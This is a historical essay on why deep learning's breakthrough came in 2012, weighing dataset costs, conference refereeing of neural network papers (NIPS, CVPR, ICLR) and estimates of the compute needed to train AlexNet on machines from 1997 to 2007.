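In 1995 a team that wanted a million labelled photographs would have had to take or scan most of them, and it could not plausibly have raised the money for that even if neural networks had been in fashion. By 2001 Google had image search and WordNet already existed, so the main thing missing was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon launched in 2005.

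Undergraduates could have labelled the images AlexNet needed in about two years. They would have needed 18 years for all of ImageNet, but AlexNet's competition set was about a tenth of the collection, and this estimate assumes that the work grows in proportion to the number of images. Li's earlier work on Caltech-101 suggests a similar figure. If she checked 9,000 images in three months, one person could check 36,000 a year, and the 1.46 million images in the competition set would take about 40 person-years, or two years for a team of twenty. At an illustrative wage of $25,000 a year, that would cost $1 million, about as much as CIFAR spent on its whole neural network programme each year. A national funding agency could have paid for this, though a young professor could hardly have raised the money.

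The supply of photographs is harder to judge. The web in 2003 may not have had 1,300 good pictures for each of a thousand categories. ImageNet's validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing website that opened only in 2004. A team that started in 2001 could probably have collected plenty of pictures of dogs and cars, but perhaps not enough of the rarer animals and tools. It might have finished a dataset with fewer categories by 2003, and something close to the set used in the ImageNet competition looks possible by about 2005. So the shortage of data was largely unavoidable in the 1990s, but for perhaps five years before ImageNet appeared it was at least partly a result of researchers' choices.

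Supporters of the fashion view can say that the neglect of neural networks explains that choice. Zachary Lipton, another researcher interviewed by Goldblum and colleagues, remembers people in computer vision and data mining saying, just before deep learning took over, that one great hand-designed feature was worth far more than any difference between algorithms. People who believe that will spend their time designing features and will not pay for a million labels, particularly if their SVMs are too slow to train on so many examples. Without the labels, neural networks keep performing worse than other methods on small datasets, which makes a large dataset seem even less worthwhile.

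The people involved don't fit this account very well. Li was hardly thinking about neural networks when she built ImageNet, and she was astonished when one won her competition. The low standing of neural networks didn't stop her from seeing the value of a huge dataset. The researchers with the most reason to want a million labelled photographs had mostly been looking for ways to manage without them. Hinton's pretraining used unlabelled data, and the MIT and New York groups collected Tiny Images for similar training. LeCun's team did build a labelled dataset, NORB, but its images showed only 50 toys.

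A low opinion of collecting data, shared by people on both sides, seems to have held back large datasets. Wissner-Gross observes that attention, funding and promotion have usually gone to those who invent algorithms, not to those who build datasets. That preference is also a research fashion, but funding more neural network laboratories would not necessarily have changed it. With more laboratories, someone might have reasoned in 2003 as Sutskever did in 2011, and asked for a million labels. But the laboratories might equally have spent the extra money on learning without labels, as the existing ones did.

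## How hard neural network papers were to publish

More laboratories would have needed more people willing to build a career on neural networks. A career in machine learning depends on getting papers into a handful of yearly conferences, where anonymous referees reject most submissions. The relevant conferences were NIPS, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and, for vision, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). Many neural network researchers remember the referees as hostile. They may be right, but almost every researcher can recall a bad referee, so it helps to count papers as well.

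### "Neural networks" in the title

In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, the Neural Information Processing Systems conference, pointed out that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely than others to be accepted. Simard and colleagues reported this in 2003 and added that submissions with SVMs, Bayesian networks or variational methods in the title were more likely to be accepted. (A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and variational methods approximate calculations that are too hard to do exactly.) This is the closest thing to a statistic in support of the view that neural networks were neglected because they were out of fashion.

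Simard and colleagues don't say how strong the correlation was or how the organisers calculated it. One of Simard's colleagues, John Platt, had invented a popular algorithm for training SVMs, so the group weren't simply partisans of neural networks.

The same correlation can appear even when no referee cares about the title, as in these invented figures, so it does not establish the obvious explanation that referees disliked neural networks.

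| Authors | Acceptances, "neural networks" in title | Acceptances, other titles |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced groups | 4 of 10 | 60 of 150 |
| Newcomers | 18 of 90 | 50 of 250 |
| All | 22 of 100 (22%) | 110 of 400 (27.5%) |

If referees accept 40% of papers from experienced groups and 20% from newcomers, whatever the title, and newcomers use "neural networks" in their titles more often, then papers with that phrase will do worse overall. Something like this may well have happened in 2000. An expert would probably have named the particular kind of network or the problem it solved, while a newcomer who had run a standard program on new data might have put "neural networks" in the title because there was little else to put there.

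The title could also mislead in the other direction. If authors believe that referees dislike a phrase, the best-informed will drop it first. Their papers then count among the "other titles", and the correlation measures only how referees treat people who still use the phrase, not how they treat neural networks.

A better test would compare how often accepted neural network papers and other accepted papers were cited. If referees held neural network papers to a higher standard, the ones they accepted should have been better than average and cited more often. The test would have to count only citations from before 2012, because the boom after AlexNet made almost any older neural network paper look important.

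### Who wrote the papers at NIPS in 2004

ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2004* lists the titles of the 207 papers NIPS published in 2004. Twenty-three titles mention kernels or support vectors, and four mention neural networks. Judging by their titles, those four papers are about chaotic behaviour in recurrent networks, chemical circuits in a test tube, flaws in analogue chips, and cryptography, and none is about recognising images or speech. One of the 23 uses a support vector machine to help assess the quality of beef, so the referees were evidently willing to accept papers on modest applications.

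Neural network researchers still had papers at the conference, but a count of titles misses them and makes it look as if they were excluded. Hinton and Bengio each had three papers there and LeCun had one, and none of the seven has "neural network" in its title. LeCun's paper used a convolutional network to find faces. Simard and Kumar Chellapilla also had a paper there, which used convolutional networks to solve the distorted-text puzzles that websites set to keep out automated programs. Its title mentions only "machine learning".

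Some of the seven papers had little to do with neural networks, so they may partly show experts moving to safer subjects. Léon Bottou, who had written the neural network simulator with LeCun, co-wrote two papers that year on making SVMs faster. Still, the conference accepted seven papers from the three best-known supporters of neural networks, so it had not shut them out.

A count of published titles also doesn't measure the rejection rate. Suppose researchers had submitted 20 papers naming neural networks and 115 naming kernels. Acceptances of 4 and 23 would both be one in five, and the referees would have been even-handed. The shortage of neural network papers would have come from what people chose to work on. Fashion could have influenced that choice too, but better referees would not have fixed the shortage.

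Neural networks had a much larger following in the rest of science. In their citation study, Cardon and colleagues found neural network research ahead of symbolic AI from the mid-1990s. They drew on 106,278 publications about neural networks, many of them probably from the boom after AlexNet, and 65,522 about symbolic AI. They also took the hundred most cited authors in publications on artificial intelligence and linked those who often appeared in the same reference lists. These authors fell into two camps, and Vapnik, the co-inventor of the SVM, was in the same one as Hinton and LeCun.

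To the rest of AI, the supporters of neural networks and of SVMs belonged to one school. Their quarrel was over a few conferences. An author whose paper NIPS rejected could try an engineering or neuroscience journal, although publication there might not have much impressed a machine learning department hiring a young professor.

### The referees' reasons

A French vision researcher told Cardon and colleagues that until 2010 nobody could publish a paper if they admitted to using a neural network in it. The NIPS papers show that he was exaggerating. He also recalled that when LeCun came to his laboratory as a guest professor, people there had to make an effort to eat with him. LeCun told them that his ten-layer network did the same thing as their kernel methods. They asked what was new, since it worked no better than the last one, and he replied that there wasn't as much data.

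A referee would have had an ordinary reason to reject a neural network paper. Conference reviewers expect a new method to beat the old ones, and a method that needs more data than anyone has will usually match them at best. This rule is sensible for judging individual papers, but it puts methods that do better only at a larger scale at a disadvantage.

Another interviewee, a French pioneer of deep learning, remembered SVM supporters objecting to every submission because neural networks weren't convex. LeCun called this "convexitis". It is a poor objection to a paper that reports fewer errors, because convexity makes training predictable but doesn't make a system better at reading digits. Convexity is a fair way to choose between two methods that make equally many errors.

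In *Hinton Turing Lecture 2018 Deep Learning*, Hinton said that NIPS once rejected a paper of his. A friend on the programme committee told him that the committee had received two papers on deep learning and had already accepted the other one. Hinton also said that in about 2009, an ICML referee wrote in a review of a paper by Bengio that neural networks had no place in a machine learning conference.

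If the friend's explanation was accurate, NIPS had a double standard, since nobody seems to have thought 23 papers on kernels too many. But one deep learning paper was not a fixed limit. For 2007, ML Anthology lists two papers by Hinton at NIPS, one of them with "Deep Belief Nets" in its title, as well as two at ICML and one at CVPR. (A deep belief net is the kind of network that Hinton trained with his pretraining method.)

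Bengio's referee is harder to excuse, because he or she objected to the subject regardless of the quality of the work, which is prejudice. But this was not the conference's policy. ICML (2009) held a workshop on learning several layers of features, with Hinton and Bengio among the organisers. NIPS invited Hinton to give one of its named lectures the same year. *NIPS 2010* (2010), a post on a computer vision blog, describes a panel at the next year's NIPS deep learning workshop with Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Jitendra Malik, one of the most prominent vision researchers of the time.

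In 2006, *Science*, which is harder to get into than any of these conferences, published a paper by Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov with "Neural Networks" in its title. So by then the leaders of the field could publish. Their students and people at less famous universities may have had a harder time, but nobody has collected their stories.

### The afternoon of 6 December 2007

According to Cardon and colleagues, NIPS refused the deep learning researchers' papers in 2007, so the researchers organised an offshoot conference at the Hyatt Hotel in Vancouver and drove participants there. In a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?", LeCun presented results in which networks beat SVMs, and argued that attachment to theory was holding back new designs.

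NIPS's own announcement makes this sound less like a revolt. *Neuro-Thursday* advertises a "Deep Learning Satellite Meeting" from 2:00 to 5:30 on the last afternoon of the main conference. The meeting was free but required separate registration, and a free bus afterwards took people to the official workshops in Whistler. The announcement even says that deep learning algorithms had been "beating the state-of-the-art in certain areas".

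NIPS probably rejected a deep learning workshop rather than papers. *NIPS workshops extended to 3 days*, a post on the machine learning blog hunch.net, explained that there were too many interesting workshops to fit into two days. In the only comment, a reader asked why the organisers had turned down the deep learning proposal, and no one replied. Lack of room is a plausible reason, but so is lack of interest, since the organisers found room for other subjects.

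But NIPS also gave Hinton an official tutorial at that year's conference. His *2007 NIPS Tutorial on Deep Belief Nets* begins with a history of neural networks and discusses SVMs under the heading "A temporary digression". The organisers would hardly have given him a tutorial if they had wanted to silence him. They may have felt that one large slot for deep learning was enough, which would not have been persecution, even if it disappointed the people who proposed the workshop.

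### LeCun withdraws a paper

In 2012 LeCun wrote to the organisers of CVPR to withdraw a paper, and his letter soon circulated online. The paper was about scene parsing, which means labelling every pixel of a photograph as sky, road, cow and so on. The program groups similar neighbouring pixels into small regions, then merges these step by step into larger ones, forming a tree with the whole image at the top. A convolutional network calculates features around each pixel at several scales, and a classifier uses them to predict what each region contains. The program then chooses regions that together cover the image and are as pure as possible, so it selects a region that is nearly all cow over a bigger one that is half cow and half grass.

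LeCun wrote that the method beat all published results on three standard data sets, ran about ten times as fast as its competitors and used no hand-designed features. He was amazed that the referees had counted the lack of hand-designed features against it, and said he could not think how to answer them without insulting them. Hinton, who seems to have the same paper in mind, says one referee thought it gave no insight into computer vision because everything was learned.

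This objection is somewhat more reasonable than Hinton makes it sound. One of Cardon and colleagues' interviewees says that vision researchers thought you should be able to explain why each part of a system was there. Someone with that aim learns little from a list of weights. But CVPR also judged methods by their error rates, and on that standard the paper should have done well. Requiring low error rates from hand-designed systems, but both low error rates and insight from learned ones, sets neural networks a harder test. If LeCun and Hinton describe the reviews correctly, this is the best-documented example of research fashion in refereeing. But both were on the same side, and the referees have not given their version.

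The CVPR rejection barely delayed the paper. *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (2012) appeared at ICML in Edinburgh that June, the same month as CVPR. A longer version, *Learning Hierarchical Features for Scene Labeling* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2013), followed in a leading computer vision journal. But LeCun reached fewer vision researchers, because most of them went to CVPR and not to ICML.

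LeCun's letter said that he was giving up on vision conferences but might come back when more than half the referees knew his methods and weren't hostile to them. AlexNet changed referees' minds, probably sooner than he expected. In June 2013, LeCun (2013) spoke at a CVPR workshop about the fields that learned features had revolutionized. By 2015 the pressure had reversed, and vision researchers joked that CVPR would hardly accept a paper that didn't compare its results with a convolutional network's.

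The episode came in the last year of the lag, when the evidence for neural networks was already good. Earlier sceptics had more of an excuse. Even LeCun wrote, in slides for a 2008 panel discussion, that feature learning for object recognition "has not worked as well as for handwriting recognition". He thought the answer was to move beyond SVMs, but a referee could reasonably have read the same results and remained unconvinced.

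### Other people's rejections

Many authors were also unhappy with the reviews at ICML, the conference that accepted LeCun's paper. ICML (2012) surveyed authors about what most of their reviews had been like, and the answers seem to come from people whose papers were rejected. Of the 261 who replied, 66 said that the reviews were of low quality and 48 that the reviewers had not understood the paper, so 44% had much the same complaint as LeCun. One respondent wrote that really novel papers "are almost always rejected" and claimed to have seen machine learning conferences turn down papers that had won awards or got into major journals. Another said that many reviewers were too junior.

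These authors worked on all sorts of subjects. If hundreds of people feel misunderstood by referees every year, a few dozen of them will work on neural networks and a few will later be famous. Their memories of unfair reviews will be accurate, but they won't show that neural network papers fared worse than papers on other subjects. To show that, one would need to compare the fraction of good neural network papers that referees rejected with the same fraction for other subjects.

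LeCun's later record gives some idea of how much rejection to expect even without prejudice against the method. NeurIPS (formerly NIPS) rejected one of his papers in 2021, when neural networks dominated the conference. When someone asked on LinkedIn whether that was possible, LeCun replied that the conference had rejected a number of his papers over the years, Analytics India Magazine reported. He added that its reviewers don't know who wrote a paper, and that this is generally a good thing.

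### A conference with public reviews

In a proposal on his website, LeCun argued that selective conferences favour small improvements to established methods over new ideas. He proposed that authors post their papers publicly as soon as they finished them. Any group of researchers could then act as a reviewing body, choosing papers and publishing its opinions of them. A group would earn a reputation by recognising good work early.

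LeCun's proposal might help an unpopular method because a paper would need only one group of sympathetic readers, and they could come looking for it. If a paper instead needs the support of two out of three referees chosen at random, and one referee in five is willing to consider neural networks, the chance of getting at least two open-minded referees is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10%, however good the paper is. If half the referees are open-minded, as LeCun demanded in his letter, the chance is 50%.

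He and Bengio founded the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which first met in 2013 and tried out part of this. Authors posted their papers publicly when they submitted them, the conference published the anonymous reviews, and anyone could post signed comments. In one exchange from the first year, preserved in a data set on Hugging Face, Danqi Chen and three colleagues thanked their reviewers, agreed with most of the criticism and said they had added a comparison with a rival method. Everyone could read the objections and judge whether the authors had met them, whereas the public knew what LeCun's CVPR referees had written only from his own account.

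Three years later, Zachary Lipton described how this was working in KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment*. Authors had nearly three months between submission and decision, partly so that they could fix superficial faults rather than have their papers rejected for them. Lipton, who had one paper accepted and one rejected, thought the reviews were mostly very good and valued having nearly 900 of them to learn from. The public comments disappointed him. Most papers received none, although LeCun's idea depended on strangers finding and assessing neglected work. Some authors asked Lipton to comment on their papers, presumably hoping for praise.

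ICLR has since adopted the conventional practice of hiding authors' names from reviewers. After a fault in its reviewing website put participants' anonymity at risk, ICLR (2025) had to restore earlier versions of its reviews and reassign the people overseeing them.

The first ICLR also made a famous mistake when it rejected the original word2vec paper from its main programme. Word2vec represents each word as a list of a few hundred numbers, so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. It soon became one of the most widely used methods in language processing. Neural network researchers had founded the conference for their own subject, so its reviewers can't have been prejudiced against neural networks. They misjudged a good paper, as referees at NIPS and CVPR may often have done in the years before.

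ICLR began after AlexNet, so it could not have shortened the lag. A similar conference might have been possible in the late 1990s, since it needs little more than a website and willing reviewers, but it would not have given neural network researchers the attention they lacked from people who didn't attend their meetings. They could already meet each other at the yearly workshop on learning that LeCun had run at Snowbird, Utah, since 1986.

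### What a biased referee costs

Suppose that referees accept 25% of ordinary papers but only 15% of equally good ones on neural networks, that each attempt is independent, and that authors can try again every four months. The average ordinary paper needs four attempts, so it gets in a year after its first submission. The average neural network paper needs 6.7 attempts and gets in after 23 months. This fairly strong bias therefore delays the average neural network paper by about 11 months. If deep learning had depended on six discoveries, each building on the published version of the last, the delays would add up to five or six years. In practice the total would be much smaller, because researchers in the few laboratories involved knew one another and didn't have to wait for publication to learn what the others were doing.

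The effect on students could be larger. Suppose a doctoral student submits papers twelve times and needs three acceptances to get an academic job. Her chance of getting them is 61% if the acceptance rate is 25%, but only 26% if the rate is 15%. The same bias that delays a paper by less than a year would therefore more than halve the number of young researchers who could stay in the field, and a sensible student who knew the odds might not enter it. Bengio's students, who worried that reviewers would reject their papers, were weighing this risk, even if they misjudged the rates.

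Hinton had more rejections to complain about than most, but in the same lecture he called the increase in computing power the deciding factor, and gave much of the credit for deep learning to the people who built fast computers and large databases. He also said that vision researchers all changed their methods within a year of seeing AlexNet's results.

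## Whether AlexNet could have been trained in the early 2000s

If computing power was the deciding factor, as Hinton said, a team with AlexNet's design and a million labelled photographs in 2003 still could not have trained the network. One can test this by counting the operations in AlexNet's training and calculating how long older computers would have taken to perform them.

### Half a billion billion operations

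For each image, a convolutional layer does one multiplication for every weight in every filter, at every position where the network applies the filter. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters. Each covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the network applies it at 55 × 55 = 3,025 positions. The layer therefore does about 105 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the computation behind well-known AI systems, puts the total for all layers at 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image.

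The usual method, described in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, is to add the operations in a forward pass to those in a backward pass and multiply by the number of passes. A multiply-add counts as two operations. With the backward pass again counted as twice the forward pass, the two together take three times as much work as the forward pass alone. AlexNet went through 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, so its training took

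0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

OpenAI's own figure is 4.7 × 10¹⁷, and it made a second estimate from the hardware. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, each rated at 1.58 trillion operations per second. Programs never reach the rated speed, and OpenAI assumed they reached a third of it. Five and a half days is 475,200 seconds, so the cards performed

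2 × 1.58 × 10¹² × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

The close agreement is partly luck, since the one-third figure is a guess from experience and OpenAI claims its estimate is accurate only to within a factor of two or three. I use 5 × 10¹⁷ below.

Training AlexNet could have taken almost a third less computation with little loss of accuracy. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained it and found that its top-5 accuracy was 78.8% after 62 of the 90 passes through the training data, compared with 79.1% at the end.

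### The same run on older machines

A single PC is the slowest candidate for training AlexNet. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) timed the training of a digit network with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units on a 3 GHz Pentium 4, a good desktop processor of about 2003. The Pentium 4 trained on 89 digits a second with ordinary code and 2.2 times as many with Intel's mathematics library. By the paper's count, each digit takes about 3,000 multiply-adds per input, or 4.7 million operations in all, so the faster rate is about 0.92 billion operations per second. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken 17 years.

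But people were already joining PCs together to train neural networks. *92c/MFlops/s, Ultra-Large-Scale Neural-Network Training on a PIII Cluster* (2019), which describes work done in 2000, reports training one on a $150,913 cluster of 196 Pentium III processors at a sustained 163 billion operations per second. One run performed 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations in 57 hours, and training AlexNet took only about sixteen times as many.

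In August 2003 the University of Kentucky (2003) announced a cluster of 128 PCs with Athlon processors that cost $39,454. It reached 471 billion operations per second on Linpack, which measures how fast a computer solves a large system of equations. The list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers uses the same benchmark. ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, scored about 1.07 trillion in 1997, and Japan's Earth Simulator scored about 35.9 trillion in 2002.

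Neural network training would have run more slowly than Linpack on these three machines, so the table uses a quarter of their Linpack speed. For the Kentucky cluster, this is about 11% of the theoretical maximum, lower than the 17% that OpenAI assumes for ordinary processors. The row for 100 Pentium 4s excludes the time they would have spent communicating with each other.

| Machine | Assumed speed (billion operations per second) | One run | 100 runs in succession |
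|---|---|---|---|
| One Pentium 4, about 2003 | 0.92 | 17 years | 1,700 years |
| 100 Pentium 4s | 92 | 63 days | 17 years |
| 196 Pentium IIIs, 2000 | 163 | 36 days | 10 years |
| Kentucky cluster, 2003 | 118 | 49 days | 13 years |
| ASCI Red, 1997 | 270 | 21 days | 6 years |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | 9,000 | 15 hours | 64 days |
| Two GTX 580 cards, 2012 | 1,050 | 5.5 days | 18 months |

By 2000, on these figures, a university with a cluster could have trained AlexNet once in a month or two. The Pentium III row is the best evidence, because its speed comes from actual neural network training. The paper behind that row also proposed training networks with millions of weights, on a similar number of examples, to recognise speech and faces, so the ambition to train large networks already existed.

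Prices fell extremely fast. Training AlexNet in 30 days takes a sustained 193 billion operations per second. The University of Kentucky says that supercomputers cost about $1 million per billion operations per second in the early 1990s, which would have made the machine $193 million. In 2000 the usual price was around $10,000, according to Computing's *Students build super cheap supercomputer*, so a conventional supercomputer would have cost about $1.9 million. The Pentium III cluster's price works out at $180,000 for the same job, and the Kentucky cluster's, at a quarter of its benchmark speed, at $65,000. By 2012 two graphics cards costing about $300 each could do it in under a week. (These are prices for equipment only. Volunteers assembled the Kentucky cluster, and nobody has counted their wages or the electricity.)

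### Memory, disks and cables

Limited memory can slow training even when the processor is fast enough. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up 240 MB at four bytes each. Training also requires storing a correction for each weight and usually a running average of past corrections, which brings the total to 720 MB. Many PCs in 2003 had 512 MB or less, so a team using them would have had to divide the network between machines.

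Disk space was not a serious problem. An uncompressed set of 1.2 million colour photographs, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, takes up 236 GB, or less than 2 GB per machine when split across 128 PCs.

The biggest obstacle would have been the slow cables between the machines. In the simplest scheme, each PC has a copy of the neural network and processes its own share of the photographs, and the PCs add up their corrections before changing the weights. If they do this after every 256 photographs, as Hernandez and Brown did in their re-runs, training requires about 422,000 exchanges. To add up 240 MB of corrections, each PC sends roughly 480 MB. This takes 38 seconds over the standard office network of the time, which carried 12.5 MB per second, so all the exchanges together take six months. The arithmetic would have taken the Kentucky cluster only 12 days at its full benchmark speed. Gigabit cables,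 ten times as fast, would have cut the six months to 19 days.

Figures from the University of Kentucky give some idea of how common this problem was. Machines on the 2003 supercomputer list that used the standard network averaged less than 8.5% of their theoretical speed on Linpack, and those with gigabit networks averaged about 30%. Kentucky did better with a cable layout designed by a computer program.

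Someone who knew AlexNet's structure could also have avoided most of the network traffic. AlexNet's last three layers contain about 96% of the weights but do only 8% of the arithmetic, so about eight PCs could have handled those layers while the others shared the convolutions. The other PCs would then have had to combine corrections for just the 2.3 million convolutional weights, send the outputs of the last convolutional layer to the eight PCs, and receive error signals back. By my rough estimate, this would have cut communication time from six months to two or three weeks, even on the slow network.

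So only a team with good programmers could have achieved the times in the table. The Pentium III run doesn't settle whether AlexNet could have been trained that fast, because its network had far fewer weights and the processors had much less data to exchange. With the simple scheme and cheap cables, a team in 2003 might have waited half a year, found a bug and given up.

### Programming chips that drew triangles

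Graphics chips later removed the need for a cluster, but in 2003 they were not much use for training neural networks. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard claimed the idea of training on them in a Microsoft patent application, *System and method for accelerating and optimizing the processing of machine learning*, with a priority date of 9 December 2003. Simard had also published the simple recipe for convolutional networks that year.

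Microsoft had a practical reason to be interested in graphics cards. Steinkraus and colleagues write that training a handwriting recogniser could take more than three weeks. One of them had been involved in several attempts to speed up machine learning with special hardware, most of which had ended badly because the machines were expensive, hard to program and obsolete within a few years. Graphics cards cost $200 to $500, and a program written for one generation also ran on the next, faster one.

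In the early 2000s, a programmer who wanted to do general arithmetic on a graphics chip had to write it as drawing commands. To add two lists of numbers, the program stored them as images and told the chip to draw a triangle over a rectangle of memory, setting the colour of each pixel to the sum of the two stored values. A neural network unit has to add up many products, but the chip could not pass numbers between neighbouring pixels, so the program had to draw repeatedly, adding more of the products each time.

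In 2005, an Nvidia card trained the network with 1,000 hidden units 3.3 times as fast as the Pentium 4 running ordinary code, but only 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium 4 running Intel's library. At that speed, training AlexNet would have taken more than 11 years. An ATI card was seven times as fast as the Pentium 4 running ordinary code, but it stored numbers with so little precision that it rounded away many of the tiny changes training makes to each weight. The finished network made about twice as many errors as a result.

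Steinkraus and colleagues also considered running other methods on the graphics chip, including SVMs, but ruled them out because they needed to fetch too much from memory. This is a small example of Hooker's hardware lottery, seven years before AlexNet. A reader of the paper in 2005 could have learned that the chips improving fastest happened to suit neural networks but not SVMs, their main rival.

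Convolutions needed another trick, which Simard, Kumar Chellapilla and a colleague described in 2006 in *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*. They turned each convolutional layer into one large matrix multiplication. For the six-pixel row from earlier and a two-pixel filter, the program writes the five neighbouring pairs as the rows of a table, which holds 10 numbers instead of 6, and multiplies the table by the filter's two weights. With many filters, the weights form a table too. Storing most pixels twice wastes memory, but the program could use libraries that programmers had spent years making fast at matrix multiplication. The paper used this method on both ordinary processors and graphics chips.

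In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, which let programmers use its graphics chips without expressing their computations as graphics operations. By 2009 researchers were reporting that graphics chips trained large deep belief nets up to 70 times as fast as a two-core processor, and convolutional networks about 100 times as fast.

Such comparisons overstate the graphics chip's advantage if nobody has tuned the program for the ordinary processor, as the effect of Intel's library shows. But a lack of tuning can't fully explain the jump from about 3 to about 100 within four years. The graphics chips had also become much faster, and programmers could finally use them properly.

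Better software was still scarce. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Object Classification in CUDA*, a report from the University of Toronto, says that a search for existing code for general two-dimensional convolutions found none. It also relays word from LeCun that students in California claimed a hundredfold speed-up. News of a basic tool for training convolutional networks was therefore still spreading between laboratories by word of mouth after chips that could run it were on sale. A larger field would probably have had a shared program sooner.

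But I doubt that greater enthusiasm for neural networks could have sped up the development of graphics chips much. Simard's group was enthusiastic in 2003 but found graphics cards too imprecise or too slow. Starting earlier on graphics chips would have gained perhaps a year or two, after 2007. Before then, training AlexNet would have required a cluster or a supercomputer.

### The first run and the hundredth

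The imaginary team has so far known things that the real team did not know for certain: the number of layers, the size of the starting weights, the rate at which to change them, and that two months of training would succeed. In the year of adjusting and retraining that Hsu describes, Krizhevsky's computer could have completed at most 66 full runs of five and a half days each. He probably stopped many runs early, and his work on CIFAR-10 had already taught him a good deal.

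A reasonable guess, therefore, is that a team starting with less experience would have needed the compute of a hundred full runs, or 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, for the search. This could be too high, since small experiments use less compute than full runs, or far too low if, as Gwern argues, finding the recipe takes a long series of failures.

A hundred runs would have taken the Pentium III cluster ten years, as the last column of the table shows. But runs with different settings don't depend on each other, so ten such clusters, costing about $1.5 million, could have done them in a year.

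Money could not easily have shortened a single run. If each batch of experiments took 36 days, a team in 2000 could have learned from its mistakes about ten times a year, however many clusters it owned. Krizhevsky could do so every five or six days, and sooner when a run was obviously failing. The earlier team would have had to choose its experiments more carefully, and choose ten at a time before seeing the results of any of them.

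Better methods would also have reduced the need for hardware. Hernandez and Brown measured how much computation later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. GoogLeNet, from 2014, needed 4.3 times less than AlexNet. It used 2.6 times as much computation per photograph but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the training data. By 2019, EfficientNet needed 44 times less than AlexNet, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is about a third of what the Pentium III cluster performed in its 57-hour run in 2000.

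Judging by operation counts, a computer from 2000 could have trained EfficientNet to AlexNet's accuracy over a weekend, if anyone had known how to build it. But researchers used far more computation to find such designs than it takes to train one. Hernandez and Brown credit the improvement in efficiency partly to automatic searches through possible designs. OpenAI estimates that one such search trained 12,800 networks and used 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, nearly 4,000 times as many as AlexNet's training.

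This weakens the claim that the computers of 2000 couldn't have trained AlexNet, but it strengthens the claim that researchers needed faster computers to learn how to train it. Training AlexNet was physically possible before 2012, so the second claim is the better defence of the hardware view.

### What people did with the computers they had

The network that Google trained on 16,000 processor cores in 2012, which Hooker mentions, was much larger than AlexNet. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (Ranzato, Monga and colleagues, 2012) describes a network with nine layers and a billion connections, trained on 10 million images from the internet for three days on 1,000 machines. Even if each core had been no faster than the Pentium 4, and half the time had gone on communication, the cluster could have trained AlexNet in about 19 hours.

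Google used a thousand machines for three days to train a network on unlabeled images. The network learned by trying to reproduce the images from a compressed description, and the aim was to find out whether it would develop a face detector without being told which images contained faces. It would be unfair to judge this as a failed attempt at AlexNet. But it shows that a company could have the hardware and be keen on neural networks, and still pursue a different approach from the one that changed computer vision that autumn.

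*Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, which repeated Google's experiment on a few machines with graphics chips, describes two ways to get more computing power, "scaling out" to many machines and "scaling up" with faster chips. Before 2007, scaling out was the only choice for a large network, which favoured rich organisations with staff to manage the machines. Graphics chips made scaling up practical for graduate students, and this may be their main contribution to the history of deep learning, because the people who most wanted to train large networks were mostly at universities.

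OpenAI's longer survey of training runs fits this account. From 1959 to 2012, the computation used in well-known results doubled about every two years, roughly as fast as chips improved. Afterwards it doubled every 3.4 months, mainly because people used more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. OpenAI adds that the periods when AI was out of favour seem to have had little effect on the earlier trend. This counts somewhat against the fashion view, which might lead one to expect a dip in the late 1990s. But the survey covers only results that became well known, and its older figures are accurate only to within a factor of ten. The trend would also have been steady if researchers had bought whatever a modest grant allowed each year and nobody had tried spending a hundred times as much.

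AlexNet didn't need an unusual amount of computation for its time. It used sixteen times as many operations as the Pentium III run twelve years earlier, whereas doubling every two years would have led to a sixty-four-fold increase.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*, used a model of communication between chips to work out the largest training run that someone with unlimited money could have completed in 2012, using GTX 580 cards for three months without wasting too much of their speed. They put it at about 10²⁶ operations, which is 200 million times AlexNet's total and roughly what they think GPT-4's training needed. The run would have required 16 million cards, at a cost of about $5 billion.

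This is not a realistic plan. The simulator assumes ideal conditions and is designed for language models, some of the card's specifications are guesses, and a network that size would have learned nothing useful from 1.2 million photographs. Still, with the same chip in the same year, the gap between what a student could afford and what was technically possible was far larger than the gains chipmakers made between 1989 and 2012.

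### The earliest years

The table below gives rough dates when three kinds of organisation could have trained AlexNet, assuming that the training photographs were available. The first column of dates is for a single run, finished within about two months by people who already knew the method. The second is for a hundred runs within a year.

| Organisation | Resources | One run | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
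| University group | $50,000 for equipment | 2003 | 2007 |
| Company | $1.5 million for equipment | about 1998 | 2000 |
| National laboratory | One of the fastest supercomputers | 1997 | 2002 |

The university group's first date is based on the Kentucky cluster and its second on graphics cards. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, which went on sale in late 2006, was rated at about 350 billion operations per second. At a third of that speed, two cards could have trained AlexNet in 25 days, and seven pairs could have done a hundred runs in a year. The cards soon cost about $400, so fourteen would have used only a small part of the budget. Each had 768 MB of memory, which would have been tight, and the group would have had to write its own convolution code.

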